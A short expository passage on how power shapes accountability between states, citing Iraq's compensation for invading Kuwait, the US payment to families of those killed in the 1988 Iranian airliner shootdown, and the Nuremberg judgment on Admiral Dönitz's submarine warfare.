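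Outcome accountability depends heavily on who holds power. Iraq paid $52.4 billion in compensation for its invasion of Kuwait because it lost the war and the UN Security Council took a share of its oil revenue. The Council can't do that to a permanent member, because that member would veto the decision. Governments sometimes pay voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when one of its warships shot down an airliner in 1988. Such payments help the families, but a government that decides for itself whether to pay has little financial reason to be careful.

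States never gave foreign victims much of a right to appeal or to compensation, so competition has less to erode here than in commerce. Even a trial can leave a violation unpunished when both sides have broken the same rule. The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 submarine protocol, but they did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because the United States had waged the same kind of submarine war in the Pacific.
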